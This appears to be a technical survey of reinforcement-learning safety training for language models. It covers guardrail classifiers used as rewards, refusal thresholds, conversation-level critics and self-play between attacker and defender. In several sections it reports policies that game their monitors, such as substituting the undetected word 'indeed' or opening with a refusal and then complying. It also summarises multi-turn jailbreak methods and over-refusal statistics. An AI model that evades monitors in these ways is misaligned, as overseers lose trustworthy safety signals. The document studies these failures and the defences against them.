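The datasets' labels differ less for replies than for prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some dataset builders allow a borderline prompt because the model may answer it safely, while others would block the prompt itself. The harmlessness reward scores replies, so this disagreement should affect it less. Two modes with the same F1 can still differ, with one raising more false alarms and the other missing more harm.

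A developer can also give controversial replies partial credit. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) trains a model to write attacks by converting Qwen3Guard's labels into scores of 0 for safe, ½ for controversial and 1 for unsafe. Reversing the scale would give a reward for the defending agent. The paper warns that maximising the attacker's score alone can lead to reward hacking, in which the attacker elicits replies that score as unsafe but stray from the original harmful request.

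### Training Qwen3-4B against Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a model that can either reason in writing before it answers or answer directly. The training prompts were all harmful requests from WildJailbreak, some plain and some disguised. The team had the model answer each prompt eight times and dropped prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the training update depends on differences between replies to the same prompt. That left about 13,700 examples with reasoning and 6,700 without.

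The first reward measured only safety. It was 1 if the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The reward used strict mode, so a controversial label also earned 0.

The second, which the team calls the hybrid reward, adds a score W from WorldPM, a preference model that rates helpfulness.

| Reply | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or unsafe answer | min(−10, W) |
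| Refusal | min(−5, W) |
| Anything else | W |

The first row takes priority. An unsafe reply scores at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, however highly WorldPM rates them. The formula does not use the partner's type or a label for the prompt, so the reward is output-centric.

It therefore penalises refusals of harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. FriendliAI, which hosts the trained model, reproduces a description of the penalty as being for "unnecessary refusals", but the formula doesn't test whether a refusal was necessary. Since every training prompt was harmful, the penalty fell only on refusals that most developers would want. Under this reward, the best reply to a request for a phishing email, for example, would neither refuse nor help, but might give advice on recognising phishing. This is close to the aim of safe-completions, except that the hybrid reward caps even a well-explained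 refusal at −5.

The team tested the models on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. To avoid crediting a model for exploiting Qwen3Guard, it evaluated them with WildGuard and with Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted as a judge. WildGuard also labelled refusals.

| Model | Safe replies, by Qwen3-235B | Safe replies, by WildGuard | Refusals |
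|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Original, with reasoning | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The safety-only reward produced the near-total refusal that the earlier analysis predicts. How bad that is depends on which prompts the refusal rate covers, which the report does not specify. If it covers only the harmful prompts, refusing 96.6% of them is what many developers want. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Even if those included all 2,000 harmful prompts, it also refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones, or 64%. On the same reading, the hybrid model's 5.3% refusal rate means that it refused at most 117 of the harmful prompts and gave some other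 reply to the rest. The 5.3% therefore cannot be taken as a rate of over-refusal.

The hybrid model's safety is also uncertain, because the two evaluators differ by 11.6 percentage points without reasoning. Qwen3-235B already flagged more of the original model's replies as unsafe, but it also measured a smaller improvement. Training removed about 95% of the unsafe replies by WildGuard's count and only 74% by Qwen3-235B's. One explanation is that WildGuard misses the same kinds of harm as Qwen3Guard, so training left those in place. Another is that Qwen3-235B marks a reply as unsafe for engaging with a harmful request at all, which the hybrid reward encourages. The hybrid formula also does not specify whether controversial replies count as unsafe. If they don't, the hybrid model trained under a looser standard than the safety-only model. Without human labels, there is no way to tell how much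 each factor contributed.

The hybrid reward slightly improved the quality of ordinary answers. With reasoning, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 13.7% to 16.6%, compared with 11.7% under the safety-only reward. Its accuracy on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, a larger loss than the team's summary of retained ability suggests.

### How classifier errors move the threshold

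With perfect scorers and equal weights, helping has the higher average reward under the gated sum when the probability p that the partner is benign is above 1/2. Suppose the classifier flags a safe, helpful answer with probability f, the false-positive rate, and passes a harmful answer with probability m, the miss rate. Assume it never flags a refusal and the helpfulness judge makes no mistakes. The average rewards are then as follows.

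| | Benign partner | Adversarial partner |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 2 − f | m |
| Refusing | 1 | 1 |

Helping a benign partner gains 1 − f over refusing, and helping an adversarial partner loses 1 − m. Putting these into the general rule p > L / (G + L) gives

p > (1 − m) / (2 − f − m)

| False-positive rate f | Miss rate m | Threshold for helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 |
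| 0 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.83 |

The classifier's false alarms make the agent more cautious, and its misses make the agent more willing to help. When the two error rates are equal, the threshold stays at 0.50, but the training signal is weaker.

The effect is modest at the average error rates that benchmarks report, but errors are rarely spread evenly across subjects. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 5% overall might flag 80% of good answers about malware analysis, and on that subject the agent would need to be 83% sure that its partner is benign before helping. At f = 1, where every good answer is flagged, the threshold reaches 1 and the agent can never gain by helping, because a flagged answer earns the same reward as a refusal.

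The choice between strict and loose modes also changes the threshold. If strict mode had f = 0.2 and m = 0.05, and loose mode had f = 0.05 and m = 0.2, the thresholds would be 0.54 and 0.46 respectively. A developer who picks a mode to match a benchmark therefore also affects how suspicious the agent will be.

False alarms reduce the reward more when harmlessness has a larger weight. With weights w_helpful and w_harmless and a false-positive rate f, helping a benign partner gains only w_helpful − f · w_harmless on average. If harmlessness counts three times as much as helpfulness, a false-positive rate of 0.2 raises the threshold for helping from a 0.75 to a 0.88 probability that the partner is benign. Once f passes 1/3, refusing scores better even when the partner is certainly benign.

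The Qwen team's hybrid reward is sensitive to false alarms for a similar reason, since a good answer that the classifier flags scores −10, which is lower than a refusal. Suppose W is 0 for a full answer and a refusal scores −5. With no classifier errors, the threshold is 0.50. A false-positive rate of 0.2 raises it to 0.63, compared with 0.56 under the gated sum. At a false-positive rate of 0.5, helping never scores higher than refusing on average.

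These results depend on false alarms falling only on helpful answers, not on refusals. If the classifier flagged both at the same rate f, the threshold would be (1 − f − m) / (2 − f − m), and f = 0.2 would lower it to 0.44. Refusals usually contain little to flag, so the original assumption is more realistic. Developers should therefore measure false alarms separately on full answers, because a test set with many refusals will understate how often the classifier wrongly flags them.

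### Three classifiers compared as rewards

Belaire and colleagues trained the same system with three classifiers supplying the harmlessness term. They report the defense success rate (DSR), the share of adversarial conversations in which the agent gives no harmful help, and the goal completion rate (GCR), the share of benign conversations in which it safely fulfils the request. One set of conversations came from CARES-18k, a dataset of questions to a clinical assistant, and the other from WildJailbreak.

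| Classifier used in training | CARES-18k DSR | CARES-18k GCR | WildJailbreak DSR | WildJailbreak GCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2b | 65.3% | 98.9% | 68.1% | 94.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 62.5% | 96.0% | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8 billion) | 58.4% | 98.1% | 63.9% | 93.6% |

The smallest classifier did about as well as Llama Guard 3 against adversaries and completed more of the benign conversations. Llama Guard 2 scored 4 to 7 points lower than the other two on DSR. The table has no error bars, but Belaire and colleagues report error margins of 1.8 to 5.9 points for DSR in another test of their method. The ranking of the top two classifiers could easily be due to chance, and even Llama Guard 2's lower score may be too.

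Benchmark accuracy would not have predicted this result. In the Qwen team's tests, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored well below Llama Guard 3 at classifying replies. Yet the 2-billion-parameter version was still competitive as a reward. Belaire and colleagues do not name the classifier that scored the test conversations, and it may have been one of those used in training.

Their design also puts much less pressure on the classifier than ordinary training does. The language model's weights stay fixed, and training fits only a critic, a function that estimates future reward. The critic chooses among a handful of candidate replies that the model writes, five by default. The policy cannot gradually learn a new style of harmful reply that the classifier misses, so the comparison gives little evidence about which classifier would hold up against a policy that could.

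### Policies that exploit the classifier

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which the reward included a bonus for intensifiers (words that add emphasis) and a monitor detected every intensifier except "indeed". When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor detected, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. In larger tests, they penalised the reward hacks that a monitor caught, and the model still hacked, almost always in ways the monitor could not detect. The paper's method is meant to confine the unwanted behaviour to one part of the network and then remove that part. These were monitors for reward hacking, not guardrail classifiers, but a model penalised by a guardrail classifier has the same incentive to misbehave in ways the classifier misses.

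Lee and colleagues tested safety scorers as rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on a mix of prompts, 40% of them harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus the scorer's probability that the reply was harmful, and on the other prompts it was 1 minus the probability that the reply was a refusal. One set of runs used WildGuard as the scorer, and the others used Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities for fixed questions.

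Two reference models also graded the replies written during training, to show what the training scorer missed. These were the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in loose mode, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI prompted as a judge. Their grades did not affect the reward. The passed-harm rate is the share of replies to harmful prompts that a reference model calls harmful but the training scorer confidently passes. The table compares the first 50 training steps with the second half of training, for two runs of each reward. HarmBench attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, was 28.7% before training.

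| Reward on harmful prompts | HarmBench attack success after training | Passed harm, by Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, by gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 1.48% → 0.54%, 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.70% → 0.44%, 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 2.41% → 3.93%, 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.42% → 1.98%, 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.27% → 0.21%, 0.16% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01%, 1.18% → 1.54% |

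Training against WildGuard was a clear success as measured by HarmBench and Qwen3Guard. But when gpt-oss was the judge, harmful replies that WildGuard passes became more common, though the increase was statistically significant in only one of the two runs. Most of the replies that account for the increase open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such replies unsafe. Scores on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, were also worse after training, at 0.046 and 0.031 in the two runs compared with 0.018 for the original model.

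This is the best available evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a guardrail classifier. The Qwen team graded the policy with a different classifier from the one that trained it, which is better than reusing the same one but works only if the second classifier has different weaknesses. On a set of 267 harmful replies, Jev confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about three.

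The form of the reward also mattered: passed harm fell when the reward was Jev's probability and rose when it was the same model's 0-or-1 verdict. Part of the reason may be that on harmful prompts, all the replies in a group scored the same in 92% of groups under the binary reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability. Developers should probably use a classifier's probabilities where they are available, although Lee and colleagues ran this comparison on one policy with one scorer.

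Jev's probability reward made the Llama model safer but worsened its ordinary answers, which won only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding a helpfulness score on the non-harmful prompts raised the win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%, with HarmBench attack success at 1.7% and 3.3%. The added score did not reliably reduce over-refusal. The model refused 42.8% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts in one run and 22.9% in the other, compared with 28.7% before training.

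Human annotators found less remaining harm than the reference models did. Two annotators read 200 replies from late in two runs that used Jev's probability. Of the replies that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label, so Qwen3Guard had greatly overstated how much harm was getting through. Nobody has done the same check on the WildGuard runs, where the gpt-oss figures may also be inflated. Two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten confidently passed replies that the final human labels marked as harmful, but the annotators had disagreed with each other on all ten.

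## Inferring intent over a whole conversation

The judges and classifiers described so far usually score one reply at a time, so an adversarial partner can get around them by spreading a harmful request over several ordinary-looking messages. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations, cites a test of defences that had reported single-digit failure rates against automated single-message attacks. Expert humans who attacked those defences over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time.

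### What a reply-by-reply score misses

A scorer that reads one message at a time misses information. Suppose a partner sends five messages, each 1.5 times as likely to come from an adversarial partner as from a benign one. If the odds that the partner is benign start at 19 to 1, a scorer that reads only the last message should lower them to about 12.7 to 1 (p = 0.93), while one that reads all five should lower them to 2.5 to 1 (p of about 0.71).

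Giving the scorer the whole conversation may not be enough. *SpecGuard* (2026) argues that guardrail classifiers ignore how turns relate over time, even when they receive the full history. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) calls current moderation systems largely ineffective against multi-turn attacks. Both research teams propose alternative defences, so they have some reason to stress this weakness.

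Scoring replies separately also ignores the effect of one reply on the next. An agent might give a safe general explanation, which an adversarial partner then quotes back as the starting point for a harmful question. The explanation receives full reward, so training does nothing to discourage it. Separate scoring treats each turn as a contextual bandit problem, in which an action affects only the immediate reward. In a Markov decision process, an action also affects the situations that follow, so training has to work out how much an earlier choice contributed to a later success or failure. This is called credit assignment.

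*TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves that good scores on single prompts cannot by themselves limit the harm in a conversation. Two models can have the same training loss on a fixed set of prompts even though one replies unsafely on every turn of a conversation and the other never does. Risk also accumulates over turns. If each turn carries at least a 5% chance of a first failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is at least 40%.

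### Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling

In *Robust Critics*, Belaire and colleagues propose Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS), which treats the whole conversation as a Markov decision process. Each turn has five steps.

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes K guesses at the partner's intent, five by default. Each guess includes an instruction for how to reply. The prompt asks for varied guesses, and one version explicitly asks for both benign and potentially problematic interpretations.
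2. A critic gives each guess z a score Q(s, z), its estimate of the total future reward if the agent acts on that guess after conversation s.
3. The program samples one guess, with probability proportional to e^Q.
4. The language model writes K candidate replies based on that guess.
5. A second critic scores the replies, and the program samples one in the same way. The partner sees only this reply.

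The reward trains only the two critics, small networks attached to the final layer of a base model. The model that writes the text stays frozen. Training the critics for an 8-billion-parameter model took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. A developer can also use the trained critics with a different model available only through an API.

The critics can choose only from the guesses the frozen model writes. If all five are wrong about the partner's purpose, the program still has to act on one of them.

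### How a critic learns from later turns

The first critic learns by temporal-difference learning, which uses the critic's own estimate for the next turn to correct its estimate for this one. In its general form, the target is

y = r + γ · V(s′)

where r is the reward for this turn, s′ is the conversation at the next turn, and V(s′) is the critic's current estimate of the reward still to come. V(s′) is 0 if the conversation has ended. The discount γ is 0.99, so later rewards count almost fully. Training moves Q(s, z) towards y.

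Suppose an adversarial partner asks for background on a sensitive subject. The agent might guess that the partner is doing coursework or that the partner is collecting pieces of a harmful plan. Either guess leads to a safe first reply, which receives a reward of 1 under the gated sum. But the coursework guess leads to a more detailed reply that the partner can build on, so the critic's estimate of later reward is only 0.2, compared with 0.9 after the suspicious guess.

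| Guess | Reward now | Expected next reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 1.20 |
| Harmful plan | 1 | 0.9 | 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1.89 |

Scoring only the first turn would leave the guesses tied. Once the critic has learned these targets, the program picks the suspicious guess two-thirds of the time and the coursework guess one-third.

The critic's input does not include the partner's label, so its estimates average over benign and adversarial partners who write similar messages, weighted by how often the simulator produced each. The critic's score therefore includes an implicit estimate of how likely the partner is to be adversarial, and the problem with the training mix described earlier affects this estimate too.

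The second critic assigns credit to tokens within a reply. Its reward includes a bonus for similarity between the reply and the chosen guess, which encourages the agent to follow the guess even when it is wrong. To measure a token's contribution, the program hides it, alone or with one other token, and calculates how much the reward falls on average. Hiding pairs helps in cases such as double negatives, where removing one "not" reverses the sentence's meaning and removing both restores it. A temporal-difference target then passes credit from later tokens to earlier ones, and a reply's score is the average over its tokens. On CARES-18k, the clinical dataset, this worked better than giving every token equal credit or giving later tokens more.

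### What the improvement proof guarantees

Belaire and colleagues prove that as K grows, the sampling in step 3 approaches a new policy over guesses:

π⁺(z | s) = π(z | s) · e^(Q(s, z)/α) / Z(s)

Here π is the frozen model's own distribution over guesses, α is a temperature that controls how strongly the scores count, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The sampling step corresponds to α = 1.

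They also prove that, for any finite K, the expected critic score of the sampled guess is at least as high as that of a guess taken directly from the model. The expected score is strictly higher if K is at least 2 and the model sometimes writes guesses with different scores. In the example, choosing between the two guesses at random gives an average score of 1.54, and weighting them by e^Q gives 1.66.

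The proposition guarantees only that the weighted average of the critic's scores is at least as high as the plain average, because guesses with higher scores get more weight. This holds whether or not the scores are right, even for a critic that gives its highest scores to harmful guesses. A higher expected return, which Belaire and colleagues say the result guarantees, also requires the critic to predict future reward accurately. Even then, a higher reward does not always mean a safer reply, because the reward includes the classifier's mistakes.

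### The regret variant

DCGS has two versions. The value version uses the critic described above, and the regret version draws on earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) studies agents whose observations an attacker may have altered, such as a self-driving car that misreads a speed limit. For each action, the method takes the reward the action would earn if the observation were accurate and subtracts the lowest reward it could earn in any true situation consistent with that observation. A large difference means the action is risky, and training minimises the sum of these differences.

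When the partner appears benign, this gives a sensible measure of caution. Under the gated sum, helping earns 2 if the partner is benign and 0 if adversarial, so its regret is 2. Refusing earns 1 either way, so its regret is 0.

The formula in *Robust Critics* takes the minimum over the agent's guesses instead. With no later turns to consider, it comes to

score(z) = β · r(z) − (1 − β) · (r(z) − m)

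where r(z) is the reward for acting on guess z and m is the lowest reward among the guesses. Belaire and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.2 worked best. With that value, the formula gives the worse guess the higher score.

| Partner | Rewards for the better and worse guess | Score of the better guess | Score of the worse guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 and 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
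| Adversarial | 1 and 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The same thing happens with other rewards. The formula simplifies to (2β − 1) · r(z) + (1 − β) · m, where m is the same for every guess, so a higher reward lowers the score whenever β is below 0.5. But Belaire and colleagues describe the sampling step as shifting probability towards high-value guesses, so the formula and the description disagree as printed.

Later turns could change the order in some cases. Suppose they follow the same formula, with γ = 0.99. With an adversarial partner, a harmful reply ends the conversation and a safe one continues it. If every later guess leads to a safe reply, each later turn adds about 0.2, and after four of them the safe guess has the higher total. With a benign partner, helping ends the conversation with a score of −0.4, while refusing now and helping on the next turn scores higher, at 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.4, or about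 −0.2. A critic trained on this formula should therefore delay helping benign partners, yet the regret version built on Zephyr-7b, a small open model, completed at least 90% of benign conversations on every dataset.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in the printed formula. Swapping the two weights would give the better guess 1.4 and the worse one 0.8. The regret term would then reduce the gap between guesses without changing their order, at least in the one-step case. The minimum in Belaire and colleagues' 2023 paper can change the order because it compares possible true situations and so varies by action. *Robust Critics* links to an anonymised copy of its code, which should show what the experiments computed. Until someone checks the code against the formula, the regret version's results are evidence for the code but not for the printed method.

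### The simulator and the results

Belaire and colleagues gave each simulated partner a prompt from a dataset as its goal. In the clinical simulations, both kinds of partner start with harmless questions and build up context before making the real request, so a gradual approach does not reveal the partner's type. The researchers trained five critics with different random seeds and tested on five sets of 100 held-out prompts.

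They compared DCGS with GPT-4o and four existing defences. CAT is a version of Zephyr-7b trained against attacks. DCR trains a model on contrasting examples to reduce over-refusal, and TPO has a model revise its answer in response to written feedback. SmoothLLM disrupts the odd-looking strings that some automated attacks add to a prompt, so it was unlikely to help against these conversations. RedBench combines harmless prompts from OR-Bench and XSTest with adversarial ones. The table gives DSR for adversarial conversations, then GCR for benign ones, except for HarmBench, which has no benign prompts.

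| Method | DSR, CARES-18k | DSR, WildJailbreak | DSR, RedBench | DSR, HarmBench | GCR, CARES-18k | GCR, WildJailbreak | GCR, RedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGS, value | 56.1% | 60.5% | 56.6% | 44.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| DCGS, regret | 62.5% | 69.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 45.0% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| CAT | 65.0% | 30.0% | 34.4% | 26.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 75.8% |
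| DCR | 17.3% | 23.2% | 56.7% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 93.1% | 99.0% |
| TPO | 14.0% | 60.0% | 52.1% | 38.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 2.0% | 56.0% | 15.0% | 13.7% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 63.0% |

The regret version has the highest DSR on three of the four datasets. CAT beats it on CARES-18k, 65.0% to 62.5%, but completes far fewer benign conversations. The value version is less impressive, since DCR matches or beats it on RedBench and HarmBench, and TPO almost matches its DSR on WildJailbreak. The main strength of DCGS is its consistency, as each rival does badly on at least one dataset. Belaire and colleagues also report that DCGS fails more slowly than the other methods as adversarial conversations get longer.

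The table has no row for Zephyr-7b without critics, so it does not show how much the critics add. A second experiment measures this for GPT-5.4-mini, using critics built on Zephyr-7b to choose among the larger model's guesses and replies.

| System | CARES-18k DSR | CARES-18k GCR | WildJailbreak DSR | WildJailbreak GCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 45.9% | 99.0% | 48.3% | 98.0% |
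| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 50.0% | 99.4% | 50.8% | 97.9% |
| No reasoning, value critics | 58.1% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 98.5% |
| No reasoning, regret critics | 75.5% | 96.2% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

The results on CARES-18k and WildJailbreak are the strongest evidence for the method. On CARES-18k, the regret critics raised DSR by 29.6 points and lowered GCR by 2.8. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the agent's partners are adversarial. If 1% of 10,000 partners are, the critics prevent about 30 cases of harmful compliance and spoil about 277 benign conversations. The change is then worthwhile if harmful compliance is more than about nine times as bad as failing a benign partner. On WildJailbreak, the critics improved DSR without lowering GCR. About a quarter of the adversarial partners on each dataset still got harmful help.

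It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the critics. Medium reasoning was meant to stand in for thinking about intent without a critic, but it does not make the model write out five different guesses. Writing out several guesses may help even if the program then picks one at random.

The results also vary with the base model. With Qwen3.5-9b, the regret version's DSR ranged from 72.1% to 89.8% across the four datasets. With a Llama model, the regret version completed only 74.4% of the benign WildJailbreak conversations, so the low over-refusal rate with Zephyr-7b does not hold for every model.

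### Training the model to state its decision

Other recent defences also use the whole conversation. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* applies ideas from control theory. It represents the conversation as a changing state and trains a network to detect and filter harmful turns. Researchers more often train the agent itself.

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short assessment of the user's intent on every turn, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. The developer knows whether each training conversation grew from a harmful or a harmless prompt. The reward is 1 if the final decision is to refuse in a harmful conversation or comply in a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. This gate needs no judge, because a program can compare the decision with the label. Since both correct decisions earn the same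 reward, complying has the higher expected reward when p, the probability that the conversation is harmless, is above 1/2.

The reward requires the model to write a reply but does not depend on what the reply says. Ma and colleagues added this requirement because the model could otherwise earn full reward by deciding to refuse and writing nothing more. They argue that the reply will follow the decision because the model writes the decision first, and they say that even before training, forcing the model to write "refuse" produced a safe reply in every case. In a second version of the method, the HarmBench classifier scores the reply, and the model can also choose to redirect a harmful request.

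A critic in DCGS passes credit back from later turns to earlier ones, whereas in *ShallowDefend*, Ma and colleagues reward and update only the final turn. They argue that attacks succeed at the end, and that scoring every turn would mostly reward the model for getting easy turns right. An agent that handles nine harmless turns well and fails on the tenth would still get 90% of the available reward. But their approach gives the model no signal to avoid an early reply that makes the last turn harder to defend.

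The table shows the results of the judge-free version. Safety is the average share of safe replies on five benchmarks, and XSB is a second test of over-refusal.

| Model | Safety | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| With the prompt only | 66.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| After training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
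| With the prompt only | 71.8% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| After training | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

Asking Qwen3-8B to assess intent and state a decision, before any training, produced more than half of the safety gain. This makes it more plausible that the written guesses also account for part of DCGS's gain.

Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, though Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. Rival defences also refused many harmless prompts. MTSA, which trains a model to prefer replies that lead to better outcomes later in the conversation, reached 84.8% safety on Qwen3-8B and wrongly refused 38.4% of XSTest prompts. Its lower safety score is some evidence that rewarding replies for later outcomes is not essential, but MTSA's different training algorithm and reply format could also explain the score.

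The choice of benign conversations may explain some of the over-refusal. Ma and colleagues took theirs from UltraChat, a collection of general dialogues. They matched these to the attacks in length and style, but a model could still learn to refuse whenever the subject is sensitive. In *TRACE* (a different method from Li and colleagues' of the same name), Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 benign ones and 600 that were sensitive but benign. Attacks on the trained model succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% against the best rival defence and 74.9% against the original model. The trained model complied with 93.3% of prompts on over-refusal benchmarks. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison only suggests that including sensitive but benign conversations helps.

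### Learning conversational safety from single prompts

Simulating conversations takes a lot of compute, and training on known attacks may not prepare a model for new ones. Li and colleagues therefore train on single harmful requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe reply, and assign credit to individual tokens.

In the safe reply, they compare the model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been stripped out. A token's immediate score r_j is the log of its probability under the normal model minus the log of its probability under the copy. Its training weight then depends on

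G_j = r_j + λ · G_{j+1}

so a token also gets credit for what follows it. In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" may have a score of 2 and "I" only 0.1. Ignoring later words and setting λ to 0.9, "I" gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. This matters because the first words strongly influence whether a refusal follows. In the unsafe reply, training lowers the probability of selected tokens and their likely substitutes, instead of penalising every word.

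Li and colleagues also give conditions under which this training limits harm over a whole conversation:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the original model's risk, added up over the situations that the trained model encounters. ρ is the share of that risk in situations that match a training request with the same harmful intent, and Δ measures how much training reduced the risk on those requests. ε measures how much the risk differs between a conversation and its matching request, and L is any new risk elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and no new risk, the limit is 31% of B. If ε is 1.5, the limit is B, so training is not guaranteed to reduce the risk. The result formalises the hope that a model will recognise the same intent in a different form, but it does not show that real conversations meet the conditions. Nor does it prove that the trained model is safer than the original,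 because the original would have had different conversations.

In experiments with five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the method had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations. Its average was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for previous methods. Scores on two general ability tests fell by at most 1.23 points, but those tests do not measure over-refusal, which is the obvious risk because the training pairs contain only harmful requests.

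### Self-play between attacker and defender

Another way to prepare for new attacks is to train the attacker as well. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model to play both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a benign one to look suspicious, and then responds to the rewritten request as the defender. In both roles, it reasons privately before it writes. When the attacker finds a weakness, the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another.

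WildGuard labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains h for a safe reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains k for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses k for the reverse. The attacker gets the opposite of both scores, so it can win by getting the defender to refuse a benign prompt. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) describes the defender as losing if it says something harmful or refuses a benign prompt.

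With a benign partner, helping gains 2k over refusing. With an adversarial partner, helping loses 2h + 2k. The defender should therefore help when

p > (h + k) / (h + 2k)

which is 2/3 if h and k are equal. A safe reply that redirects a harmful request earns 2k less than a refusal, so this reward discourages the alternatives that safe-completion training encourages.

The attacker also gets a reward for keeping the original request's label, which stops it from turning benign requests into harmful ones that WildGuard can recognise. But if WildGuard mislabels a harmful prompt as benign, the attacker wins when the defender refuses it. Self-play could then teach the defender to comply with harmful prompts that WildGuard misses.

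Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always earns 0. If some prompt led to a reply with a negative reward, the attacker would keep sending it and the defender would do better by refusing, so the roles would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and nothing shows that training reaches an equilibrium. A defender that refused everyone would also satisfy the conclusion, so the proof does not rule out over-refusal. The training reward also departs from the proof's assumption, because refusing a harmful prompt earns h + k rather than 0.

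The experiments give better reasons to use self-play. On Qwen2.5-14B, disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. The two trained models answered almost the same share of harmless XSTest prompts, 96.9% and 96.3%. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. The 95% reduction in harmful outputs that Jaques cites is close to the best result on any benchmark. Average improvements for the four ordinary models ranged from 33.4% to 45.2%.

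*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and their rewards need not be exact opposites. The defender should respond to a harmful request with safe information on a related subject, so it does not have to refuse.

Each round of Liu, Jiang and colleagues' game is a single prompt and reply. To test whether the resulting defences carry over to longer conversations, they used X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, and compared the results with those for PAIR, which keeps refining a single prompt. The table shows attack success before and after self-play.

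| Model | X-Teaming, several turns | PAIR, single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 29.7% → 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% |

Self-play cut PAIR's success rate by 39% to 51%, but X-Teaming's by only 9% to 30%. The success rate of AutoDAN, another single-prompt attack, fell by just under 40% against the two larger models but by only 13% against the smallest. After self-play, X-Teaming still succeeded against the two larger models in 80% and 66% of tests. X-Teaming's success rates are all multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of only 50 cases. If so, the 8-point improvement on the 7-billion-parameter model could easily be chance.

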